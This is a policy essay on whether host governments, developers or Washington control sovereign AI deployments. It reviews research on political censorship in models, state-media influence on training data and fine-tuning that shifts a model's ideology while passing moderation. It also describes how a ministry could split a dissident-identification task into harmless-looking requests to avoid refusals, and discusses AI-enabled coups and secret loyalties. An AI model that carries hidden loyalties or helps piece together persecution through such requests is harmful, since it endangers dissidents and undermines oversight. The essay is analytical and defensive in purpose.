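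Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions, so general technical weakness cannot explain the whole gap on sensitive ones. Switching from Chinese to English also made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, which suggests that Chinese-language training data is only part of the explanation. But their design cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of filters. In manual tests, they also saw Ernie Bot erase whole conversations, which the surrounding software must have done.

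Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so most of these figures are history. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. A third were set in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place, and within each set of three only the city names and the word for the government changed. These are the refusal rates in English:

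| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. A generally cautious model would have refused both requests. The American models were also more cautious about China, although far less so, and it is unclear why.

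The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to organise people but only 33% of requests to express an opinion. They often refused to help with organising even when the activity supported the government. A test that only asked a model for its opinion of the president would miss these refusals to help with organising.

In the same experiment in Chinese, the models more often evaded questions by giving a vague or heavily qualified answer without openly refusing. Such deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

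Liu and colleagues are more cautious than Pan and Xu about the broader claim that Chinese models are especially strict about politics. They compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for the political ones. But with only eight models, a result that large would appear about a quarter of the time if nationality had no effect. The comparison between places is much stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself.

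This experiment also cannot distinguish restrictions in the weights from filters on the company's servers, but other work suggests that at least some restrictions are in the weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carries over to smaller models trained on its answers, which a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not explain. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that models which all recognised the same sensitive content responded to it very differently. Post-training explains this better than ignorance does, since a model has to recognise a subject before it can consistently avoid it.

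A state that builds on Chinese open weights, as the UAE did with the first K2 Think, gets anything trained into the weights but not the filters that run on the Chinese company's servers.

### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, isolated the effect of training data. They made three sets of copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its training. They further trained one set on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and the third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies the same English post-training and asked them 144 questions about China.

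After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets of text had weaker effects. Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country, while the copy trained on the same amount of web text still answered that it was autocratic.

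This is good evidence that state media can shift a model's answers without any political post-training, instructions or filters, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial model, which learns from far more text. Waight and colleagues fully replicated the result with the later Llama 3.1, but that is also a 2024 model.

They also looked for state text in CulturaX, a public training dataset. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matches.

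The researchers looked for the effect in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing the original language of each, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. This test cannot isolate the effect of training data, because a company may also post-train its model differently in each language.

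The pattern extended beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, including Estonia, Norway and Kazakhstan, where the main language is spoken mostly within the country's borders, and tested two GPT and two Claude models. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to portray the government more favourably in the national language than in English. The published results come from older models, but the researchers replicated this test and two others with the newest models available at publication.

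Arabic was not among the languages, because too many countries share it. A Gulf government therefore has to compete with other Arabic sources to influence what a model learns. Influencing a model is easier for a government whose language is little used in other countries, especially if little independent text exists in that language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

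A localized model may therefore favour the government before any ministry has written an instruction. Waight and colleagues think this influence has been unintentional so far, but a government that wanted more of it could publish large amounts of free text without needing a deal with OpenAI.

### Models built in the Gulf

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models, including Jais, from G42, and Silma, from a Saudi company. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was, from "very negative" to "very positive". Asking a model for a description is closer to ordinary use than giving it a political questionnaire.

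Jais and Silma were at one extreme of the main scale, which ran roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. They were relatively unfavourable to people associated with human rights and equality. This is consistent with models reflecting the societies or governments around their makers, but the study did not investigate causes and cannot tell any of the four routes apart. It also included only two Gulf models, both from 2024. Models from Google and xAI, both American companies, also differed sharply, so a developer's own choices can matter as well as its government's.

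In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024), Ashraf, Wang and colleagues at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, wrote 5,799 questions in Arabic, over half of them about regional sensitivities. On controversial subjects, they had GPT-4o judge each answer twice, once from a government's point of view and once from its opposition's. When they asked Jais whether the Lebanese government was ignoring corruption, it replied that this was untrue and that the government was taking action. GPT-4o judged this answer safe from the government's point of view and unsafe from the opposition's.

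On the regional questions, the judge found 58% of Jais's answers harmful from the government's viewpoint and 40% from the opposition's. The figures for GPT-4o were 55% and 34%. The gap between the two viewpoints was smaller for Jais, which puts it slightly closer to the government's side in relative terms, but I would not conclude much from a difference of three or four points.

The judge was also unreliable. In a check on Arabic answers, a human agreed with only about 55% of its "harmful" verdicts. The researchers used Jais through its public website, so the results reflect both the model and its filters.

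The scoring method may matter more than the scores. A developer that trained a model to be "safe" only from the government's viewpoint would teach it to defend governments, and could honestly report the result as a safety improvement. Scoring from both viewpoints guards against this, and *Jais 2* (2026) kept that approach.

Outsiders can study the newest generation more closely. *Jais 3* (2026) presents six open models from MBZUAI, Cerebras (a chip company) and Inception42 (the G42 subsidiary that signed with OpenAI in November). The developers released the weights from every stage of training, along with samples of the data. A researcher could ask the same political questions after each stage and see where the answers changed. Nobody appears to have done this yet, and OpenAI doesn't offer comparable access to its proprietary models.

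### Training a political position into a model

Deliberately changing a model's politics takes little data. *PoliTune* (2024) showed that fine-tuning could move small open-weight models to the left or right. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, did the same to GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using between 50 and 200 examples.

One dataset contained 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers, and another contained the same questions with left-leaning answers. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

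The change spread well beyond economics, to subjects including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning training moved answers outside economics by an average of 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning training moved them by 0.17 to the left. Answers on everyday matters such as holiday plans shifted less. Training on just 50 examples of workplace advice that emphasised diversity moved answers 0.15 to the left. Nearly all the models remained as good at school mathematics as before, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the change.

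Graham and colleagues also compared post-training with something close to operator instructions, by putting five of the training examples into the original model's instructions. This reproduced most of the shift on economics, but fine-tuning usually shifted answers much more on other subjects. A ministry that wants a favourable line on one reform could probably get it with instructions. If OpenAI trained the line into the model instead, as it might for the UAE, the model's answers could also change on subjects neither side had discussed.

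The effect was much smaller in Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data also weakened it, though unevenly. The left-leaning version of GPT-4.1 still showed a significant shift in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning version showed one in only two.

It is less clear how long such a change lasts. Weights stay the same until somebody trains them again, but Graham and colleagues did not test whether later training would remove the shift. Even if it did not, a government would have to repeat the work when the developer replaced the base model.

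The experiments also did not test whether users notice a slant. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes evidence that people tend to see a model as more objective when its bias matches their own views. If that holds for national chatbots, user complaints would be a poor way to detect a slant that most citizens share.

### What an outside audit would need

Access is the first difficulty. An auditor needs an account on the country version, which may be open only to civil servants or students, and access to the global version of the same underlying model. Customers in the UAE have had to use an older generation of models than Americans could, so an auditor who compared each country's latest version could mistake a difference between generations for a political one. Asking hundreds of questions about a ruler might also get the auditor's account suspended or break local law.

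To find the cause of a difference, the auditor would also need the operator's instructions and a way to switch off the filters. With access to the weights, the auditor could examine the model's internals too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature associated with Chinese government positions in two open-weight models and measured its effect on their answers to 30 questions.

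An auditor should ask questions in matched pairs, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, with one about the home country and an otherwise identical one about another country. Some questions should ask for practical help, and some should cover subjects unrelated to the suspected line, in case training has spread it to them. The auditor should record omissions as well as refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models and found that censorship usually took the form of either refusals or omissions, rarely both. For a version covered by OpenAI's promise not to alter the balance of facts, the auditor should also check whether answers disclose what was removed to comply with the law.

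The experiments need to use several languages because a model may answer freely in English but evasively in the national language. For the UAE, that would mean at least English, standard Arabic and Emirati Arabic, and probably some of the languages its many foreign workers speak.

**Repeated runs** matter because models choose their words partly at random, so one bad answer could be chance. The same omission in 20 out of 25 answers is probably not chance.

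In a hypothetical test, an auditor writes 40 questions about the home government and 40 matching ones about a foreign government. She asks each version of the model every question 25 times in the national language, which gives 1,000 answers per version about each government. Raters who don't know which version produced each answer then check whether it leaves out the main criticism of the government concerned.

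| Invented data: answers that omit the main criticism | Global version | Country version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the home government | 12% | 41% | 29 points |
| Questions about the foreign government | 10% | 16% | 6 points |

The country version is slightly more evasive about governments in general, by 6 points. Subtracting this from the 29-point difference for the home government leaves 23 points specific to that government.

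The 25 answers to each question tend to resemble each other, so the auditor should not treat the 1,000 answers in each group as independent. She can calculate the 23-point figure separately for each of the 40 pairs and see how much it varies. If the standard deviation is 32 points, the standard error is 32/√40, or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13 to 33 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

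If she can then remove the operator's instructions and the gap falls from 23 points to 6, most of the gap probably came from the instructions. The remaining 6 points could come from post-training, filters or noise.

This comparison would miss the effect of any state media in the base model's training data, because both versions start from that model and would share the effect. To look for it, the auditor would also have to compare the global version's answers across languages, as Waight and colleagues did.

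No one seems to have published an audit like this for any sovereign deployment. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, the 2025 test of Saudi Arabia's Humain Chat, comes closest. It ran 23 prompts five times each and had three American models grade the answers, but politics was not a listed category, and there was no global version to compare. OpenAI could do such an audit much more easily than an outsider because it has access to the underlying models, but it does not appear to have published one.

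## Arguments over whether these deals make governments the principals

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now leads OpenAI's work with countries, told a Dubai technology summit in December 2026 that governments, not Sam Altman, are in charge of AI ambitions (Cabral, 2026, *Gitex 2026*). About eighteen months earlier, Marietje Schaake, a Stanford technology policy researcher and former member of the European Parliament, had argued nearly the opposite in the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’*. Others, mostly at universities and think tanks, believe that the parties share control and that each party's share changes over time.

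Osborne and Schaake disagree partly because Osborne was talking about what a country wants AI for, while Schaake was imagining a crisis.

### The case that the host state is in charge

Osborne was speaking to potential customers, and setting a country's ambitions is a much smaller power than controlling a model. But there are serious arguments for a stronger version of his claim.

The state makes the law where the service operates, and it can fine the developer or prosecute its local staff. Some critics of Stargate UAE agree but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. A sceptic in MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* says, "Any restriction to free speech that applies today would also apply to OpenAI."

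The state also commands the operator. A permit office, for example, chooses which documents the model reads, what question it answers, and what happens to the applicant afterwards. OpenAI has no reason to object to most of these choices, so the state usually gets what it wants without a dispute.

Finally, the state can reward or punish the developer by offering or withholding contracts and investment. OpenAI was seeking Emirati money in the same weeks that it signed Emirati contracts. A threat to leave is more credible when the customer has alternatives. G42 joined the Nvidia-started Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026, and its chief executive called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

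The weakness of this case is that most of these powers, such as the power to block ChatGPT within a day, act on the company or on the service around the model. Because a government cannot train the next version itself, these powers change the model only if the developer gives in.

### The case that the developer and Washington keep the last word

Schaake asks readers to imagine how much leverage the United States would have if it could turn off other countries' AI. She points out that Ukrainian officials lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar in March 2025, while the Trump administration was pushing Ukraine towards negotiations. She also expects partner governments to lose domestic expertise, which would make it harder to leave these deals later.

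People with no particular complaint about OpenAI share the worry. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, the head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, warned against relying only on systems that the country cannot inspect and that others could switch off. He wants Britain to have some AI that it can use without anyone's permission, and suggests his institute could build smaller, nationally owned models.

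The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that such alternatives will be good enough. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he argues that countries without frontier models will suffer the economic disruption of AI without controlling the systems that cause it. He expects open-weight models to fall further behind because their makers have relied on studying the best proprietary models and training on their answers, and they will have less to copy if American companies restrict access to those models. This is a forecast, and the best open-weight models are still only some months behind.

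The distribution of computing power supports Schaake and Leicht's argument. The United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, also found that American companies operate a disproportionate share of them by investment value, particularly those used for AI.

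OpenAI's proposals also leave it in a strong position. Consensus Drift's *What "Sovereign AI" Means for U.S. AI Exports* reports that OpenAI, in its submission on the American export programme, offered "sovereign compute" and "model management" together in one package. The customer would get computing power, and OpenAI would presumably keep managing the model.

But the power to end a service is poorly suited to influencing how a ministry uses it day to day. Washington is unlikely to cut off service to a partner country's tax office over a slanted answer about pensions.

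### What the Stanford survey found

Whether the deals reduce dependence is partly an empirical question, and Meinhardt and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to answer it. They reviewed public information on the main sovereignty offerings of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI up to June 2026, mostly from official announcements and company blogs, and some news reports.

They counted only projects that companies presented as serving sovereignty. An Nvidia project had to be labelled an "AI factory", for example, so an ordinary cluster of Nvidia chips did not qualify. An OpenAI project had to belong to OpenAI for Countries or to one of its European or education programmes. For cloud services, they looked for enforceable limits on where the provider processes data, or for a local organisation with a real role in running the cloud.

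| Company | What it sells as sovereignty | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Complete data centres for local operators, found in 25 countries, plus software and open-weight models | Its chips and software, since switching to a rival can mean rewriting a lot of code |
| Microsoft | Customer-held encryption keys, clouds run by local partners, and disconnected systems | Its technology, and exposure to American law where it runs the cloud |
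| Google | Limits on where it processes data, partner-run clouds and disconnected systems | Much the same as for Microsoft |
| Amazon | A separate European cloud run by staff who live in the EU, and disconnected systems | Amazon owns the European cloud through German subsidiaries |
| OpenAI | Localized access to its models, sometimes with local data centres | Customers cannot inspect or modify the models, and OpenAI works closely with the US government |

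Meinhardt and colleagues concluded that the offerings "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies". Microsoft and Amazon have practically conceded this by promising to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which suggests they think such an order is possible.

Buying from smaller companies gives a country only limited independence from foreign suppliers. Meinhardt and colleagues also found that firms around the world that advertise sovereign AI still rely on foreign chips, clouds or models. Many localized models start from American open weights. Buying from several such firms still helps, because it spreads the country's dependence so that no single supplier can cut everything off.

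The survey has limits. Public announcements describe what companies promise, while the terms that would matter in a dispute are often in confidential contracts. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all funded the institute behind the survey, and one of its four authors is a consultant to Google. Any influence from these ties would probably have favored the companies, yet the main finding is unflattering to them.

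Meinhardt and colleagues accept that many offerings keep data in the country and give local developers computing power they could not get before, so their survey does not prove that the deals are a sham. A state can gain real control over its data while remaining just as dependent on OpenAI for the model.

### The case that control is divided and keeps shifting

James Landay, who co-wrote the survey, says in Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that the main challenge is "calibrating interdependence". He advises governments to keep their options open without losing access to the best models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared five countries layer by layer and similarly found a spectrum between fully open and fully closed sovereign AI. On this view, the host state may control the records and instructions while the developer controls the weights and the US government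 controls the supply of chips.

The balance can also change after the parties sign. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI with the struggle over sovereign oil. Foreign oil companies could demand generous terms before they drilled because the host state needed their money and skills. Once the wells were producing, the companies could not move them, and the host could demand more. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971. Saudi Arabia bought a quarter of Aramco from its American owners in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980.

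The comparison with oil is less encouraging for today's hosts than it looks. In Abu Dhabi, a local company is building the campus and seems to be buying at least some of the chips, which means much of the immovable capital is Emirati. An oil well keeps producing after the foreign engineers leave, but OpenAI's model may stop working when the company's servers stop supplying keys, and even a stolen copy would soon be out of date.

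Each side becomes more dependent on the other as the work goes on. An agency redesigns its procedures around the model and stops hiring people who could do the job by hand. The developer comes to rely on the country's revenue and perhaps on its data centres. But the government may also learn enough to switch suppliers, especially if it owns the rules and data that its staff have prepared.

American policy is shifting too. Stanford FSI says the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads. According to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, the administration holds three potentially incompatible positions but may be settling on "managed (inter)dependence", in which it accepts a partner's wish for control as long as the partner doesn't seek self-sufficiency. Washington could therefore tolerate considerable local control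 in normal times and still expect to prevail in a serious dispute.

The claim that control is divided is consistent with almost any outcome. To be useful, it has to specify who would win a particular dispute.

### Two conflicts

Suppose a government asks for help identifying dissidents and, in a separate dispute, the US government orders an American developer to stop serving a country. The times below are rough estimates, except for the developer's same-day compliance, which is based on Anthropic's case in June 2026.

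| Party | The government wants to identify dissidents | Washington orders the service stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Rewords the request within minutes, or moves the job to an open-weight model within days | Seizes the building within hours but cannot use the locked weights; moves simple services to another model within weeks |
| Developer | Its model refuses at once if it recognises the purpose; the company can close an account within minutes but may take months to notice misuse | Complies the same day, or goes to court, which can take weeks or longer |
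| US government | Can restrict the user or future chip deliveries over weeks or months, if it wants to | Sends an order that takes effect within hours |

**Identifying dissidents.** Say the interior ministry has a million messages from a seized server and wants a list of people who organise protests. If it asks an OpenAI model directly, the model should refuse. But the ministry can divide the job into harmless-looking requests to translate the messages, sort them by subject, and list the names and dates in each. An ordinary program can then combine the results, so the model may never process enough of the job to detect its purpose.

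OpenAI could catch this by looking at the whole account, but API customers in the UAE region must use a setting that keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. In the similar case of Israel's Unit 8200, Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the surveillance. If OpenAI also acted that late, the ministry would lose a good tool but keep the list it had already made. Washington could also press the ministry, though it might not want to quarrel with a partner over this.

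The host state would probably get its list, with the ministry either hiding its purpose from OpenAI's model or using a different one. That supports the claim that the state has power over the result, but only weakly supports the claim that it commands OpenAI's model.

The government might instead ask OpenAI for the ChatGPT conversations of named activists. Rewording the request would not help, because OpenAI's staff would receive a legal demand and know whose records the state wanted. They could challenge or refuse the demand, and the state could respond by threatening local employees or blocking the service. Storing the records inside the country would make refusal harder. OpenAI's promises on privacy and persecution would matter most in this case, because the state could not get the records from another supplier.

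The June 2026 order is the best evidence of how fast the US government can stop an AI service. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to the company statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It announced the same day that it was disabling both models. The government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

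CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic's response cut off American customers too, so the order also did damage at home. An order aimed at one foreign government would be easier to carry out and would anger fewer American voters, because the developer could close that government's accounts and leave everyone else's open.

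The host state would have few good responses on the first day. If it took over the data centre, it would get machines and probably an encrypted file. It could freeze investments or block other American services, but that would take longer to do damage and might provoke Washington further. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so a ministry could have switched to one of them, but a broader order would have removed that option.

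Washington therefore wins quickly, as Schaake predicts, but the country's losses depend on how it prepared. A permit office that keeps its translated rules and has already tested an open-weight model might be working again within weeks. An agency that depends on a custom model and has let its experienced staff go could struggle for much longer.

These examples show how control can be divided. The host state has the advantage in ordinary use, especially when a weaker model can do the job, but the developer and the US government have it when the job needs an American frontier model. If Leicht is right that open-weight models will fall behind, more tasks may need an American frontier model.

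### Replacing officials who might refuse

Both conflicts are framed as if the host state had a single will. In practice, a ruler has to work through thousands of officials, some of whom may object. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out policy, and that these people sometimes refuse. They mention soldiers who would not support coups, as well as the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. If AI systems could do the same work, and developers trained them to obey one person, that person would no longer need anyone's consent. Davidson and colleagues call such systems "singularly loyal".

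In one of their scenarios, a popular president puts AI throughout the government and demands that it prioritize his directives, with minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, he replaces them with AI, and the courts allow it. This could happen without anyone planning a coup at the start, because a leader may simply want staff who work faster and argue less.

The full argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design and can control robots in place of soldiers. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a system that checks the paperwork for imported chicken is still far from having those capabilities.

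A hosted model with developer limits also poorly suits a ruler who wants complete obedience. OpenAI's red lines take precedence over his instructions, and he cannot train them away without the weights. If he used such a model to replace police analysts who might refuse his orders, a foreign company could still refuse them, and Washington would gain a way to stop the work. Davidson and colleagues count technically enforced terms of service among the safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone.

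Those safeguards work less well against small abuses. A clerk who handles licences for associations may recognise an applicant's name and guess why the ministry wants a rejection, but the model has only the form and the rule. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems will usually have less context than people and be easier to fool, for instance with false information about recent events. Officials can also resist quietly, in ways such as delaying a case or warning the person concerned, and OpenAI doesn't train its models to do this.

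In a state like the UAE, where the ruling families already hold power, the more relevant danger is that AI would entrench them. Davidson and colleagues say that loyal AI in government could make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents easier even if the army never used it.

A government could also automate an office with OpenAI's hosted model, let the staff go, and later move the work to an open-weight model it had retrained. OpenAI's limits would then no longer apply, and the officials who might have objected would already be gone. The government's use of the hosted model would have made this change easier without breaking any rules.

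Host governments also have reason to worry about a model's loyalty. Davidson and colleagues warn that developers could eventually build models with secret loyalties, most likely to a company's own executives, though perhaps to government officials. A state that cannot inspect the weights cannot easily rule out that its model favours the developer or Washington. There is no public evidence that any model in these deals favours either.

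### What could limit the danger

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specifications and government contracts. They also want models to obey the law, which would help in a democracy, where courts and legislatures have some independence from the person giving orders, but could do harm in an autocracy, where the ruler makes the law. OpenAI's red line against persecution is more useful in an autocracy because it doesn't depend on local law, although a ministry can still evade it by splitting the job into parts. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their safeguards for democracies.

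An independent reader could detect that kind of evasion from logs. A German court or parliamentary committee might eventually do so. In the UAE, the government would hold the most complete record and could use it to find officials who had asked the model awkward questions. Without storing the text of requests, OpenAI could still record how often each customer's requests trigger a refusal. A sudden rise in refusals would give it a reason to investigate, though a careful ministry would avoid triggering them.

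Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy critical AI from several independent providers, so that one compromised system cannot take over everything. Having several suppliers also protects a state from its developer, and would reduce the damage from an American order against a single company. It does much less to protect citizens from their own government, because a ministry that OpenAI turns down can try xAI or download an open-weight model. Developers' limits on use would be harder to evade if the main developers all adopted similar ones, but the state would then have less bargaining power.

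The usual defence of working with such governments is that they would otherwise turn to China. Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI described Stargate UAE as its first step in pre-empting China's "autocratic AI", and that some experts were sceptical.

The defence is partly convincing. A Chinese supplier might place no limits on surveillance at all, and an American company operating in the country can at least refuse some requests. If OpenAI left, the ministry would lose little that it needs to find dissidents, but ordinary people might lose a better source of information than their government would choose for them.

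However, the deals do not keep Chinese models out, since G42 still helped build the first K2 Think on Alibaba's weights. The claim that refusal would drive a state to China is therefore more plausible for data centres and long-term contracts, which partly exclude rivals, than for models.

The argument also supports offering these states a service with limits, but not relaxing those limits when a customer objects. The supposed advantage over a Chinese supplier is that OpenAI would refuse to help with persecution. If OpenAI agreed to help whenever a ministry threatened to use Alibaba's model instead, the ministry would get the same help from either company.
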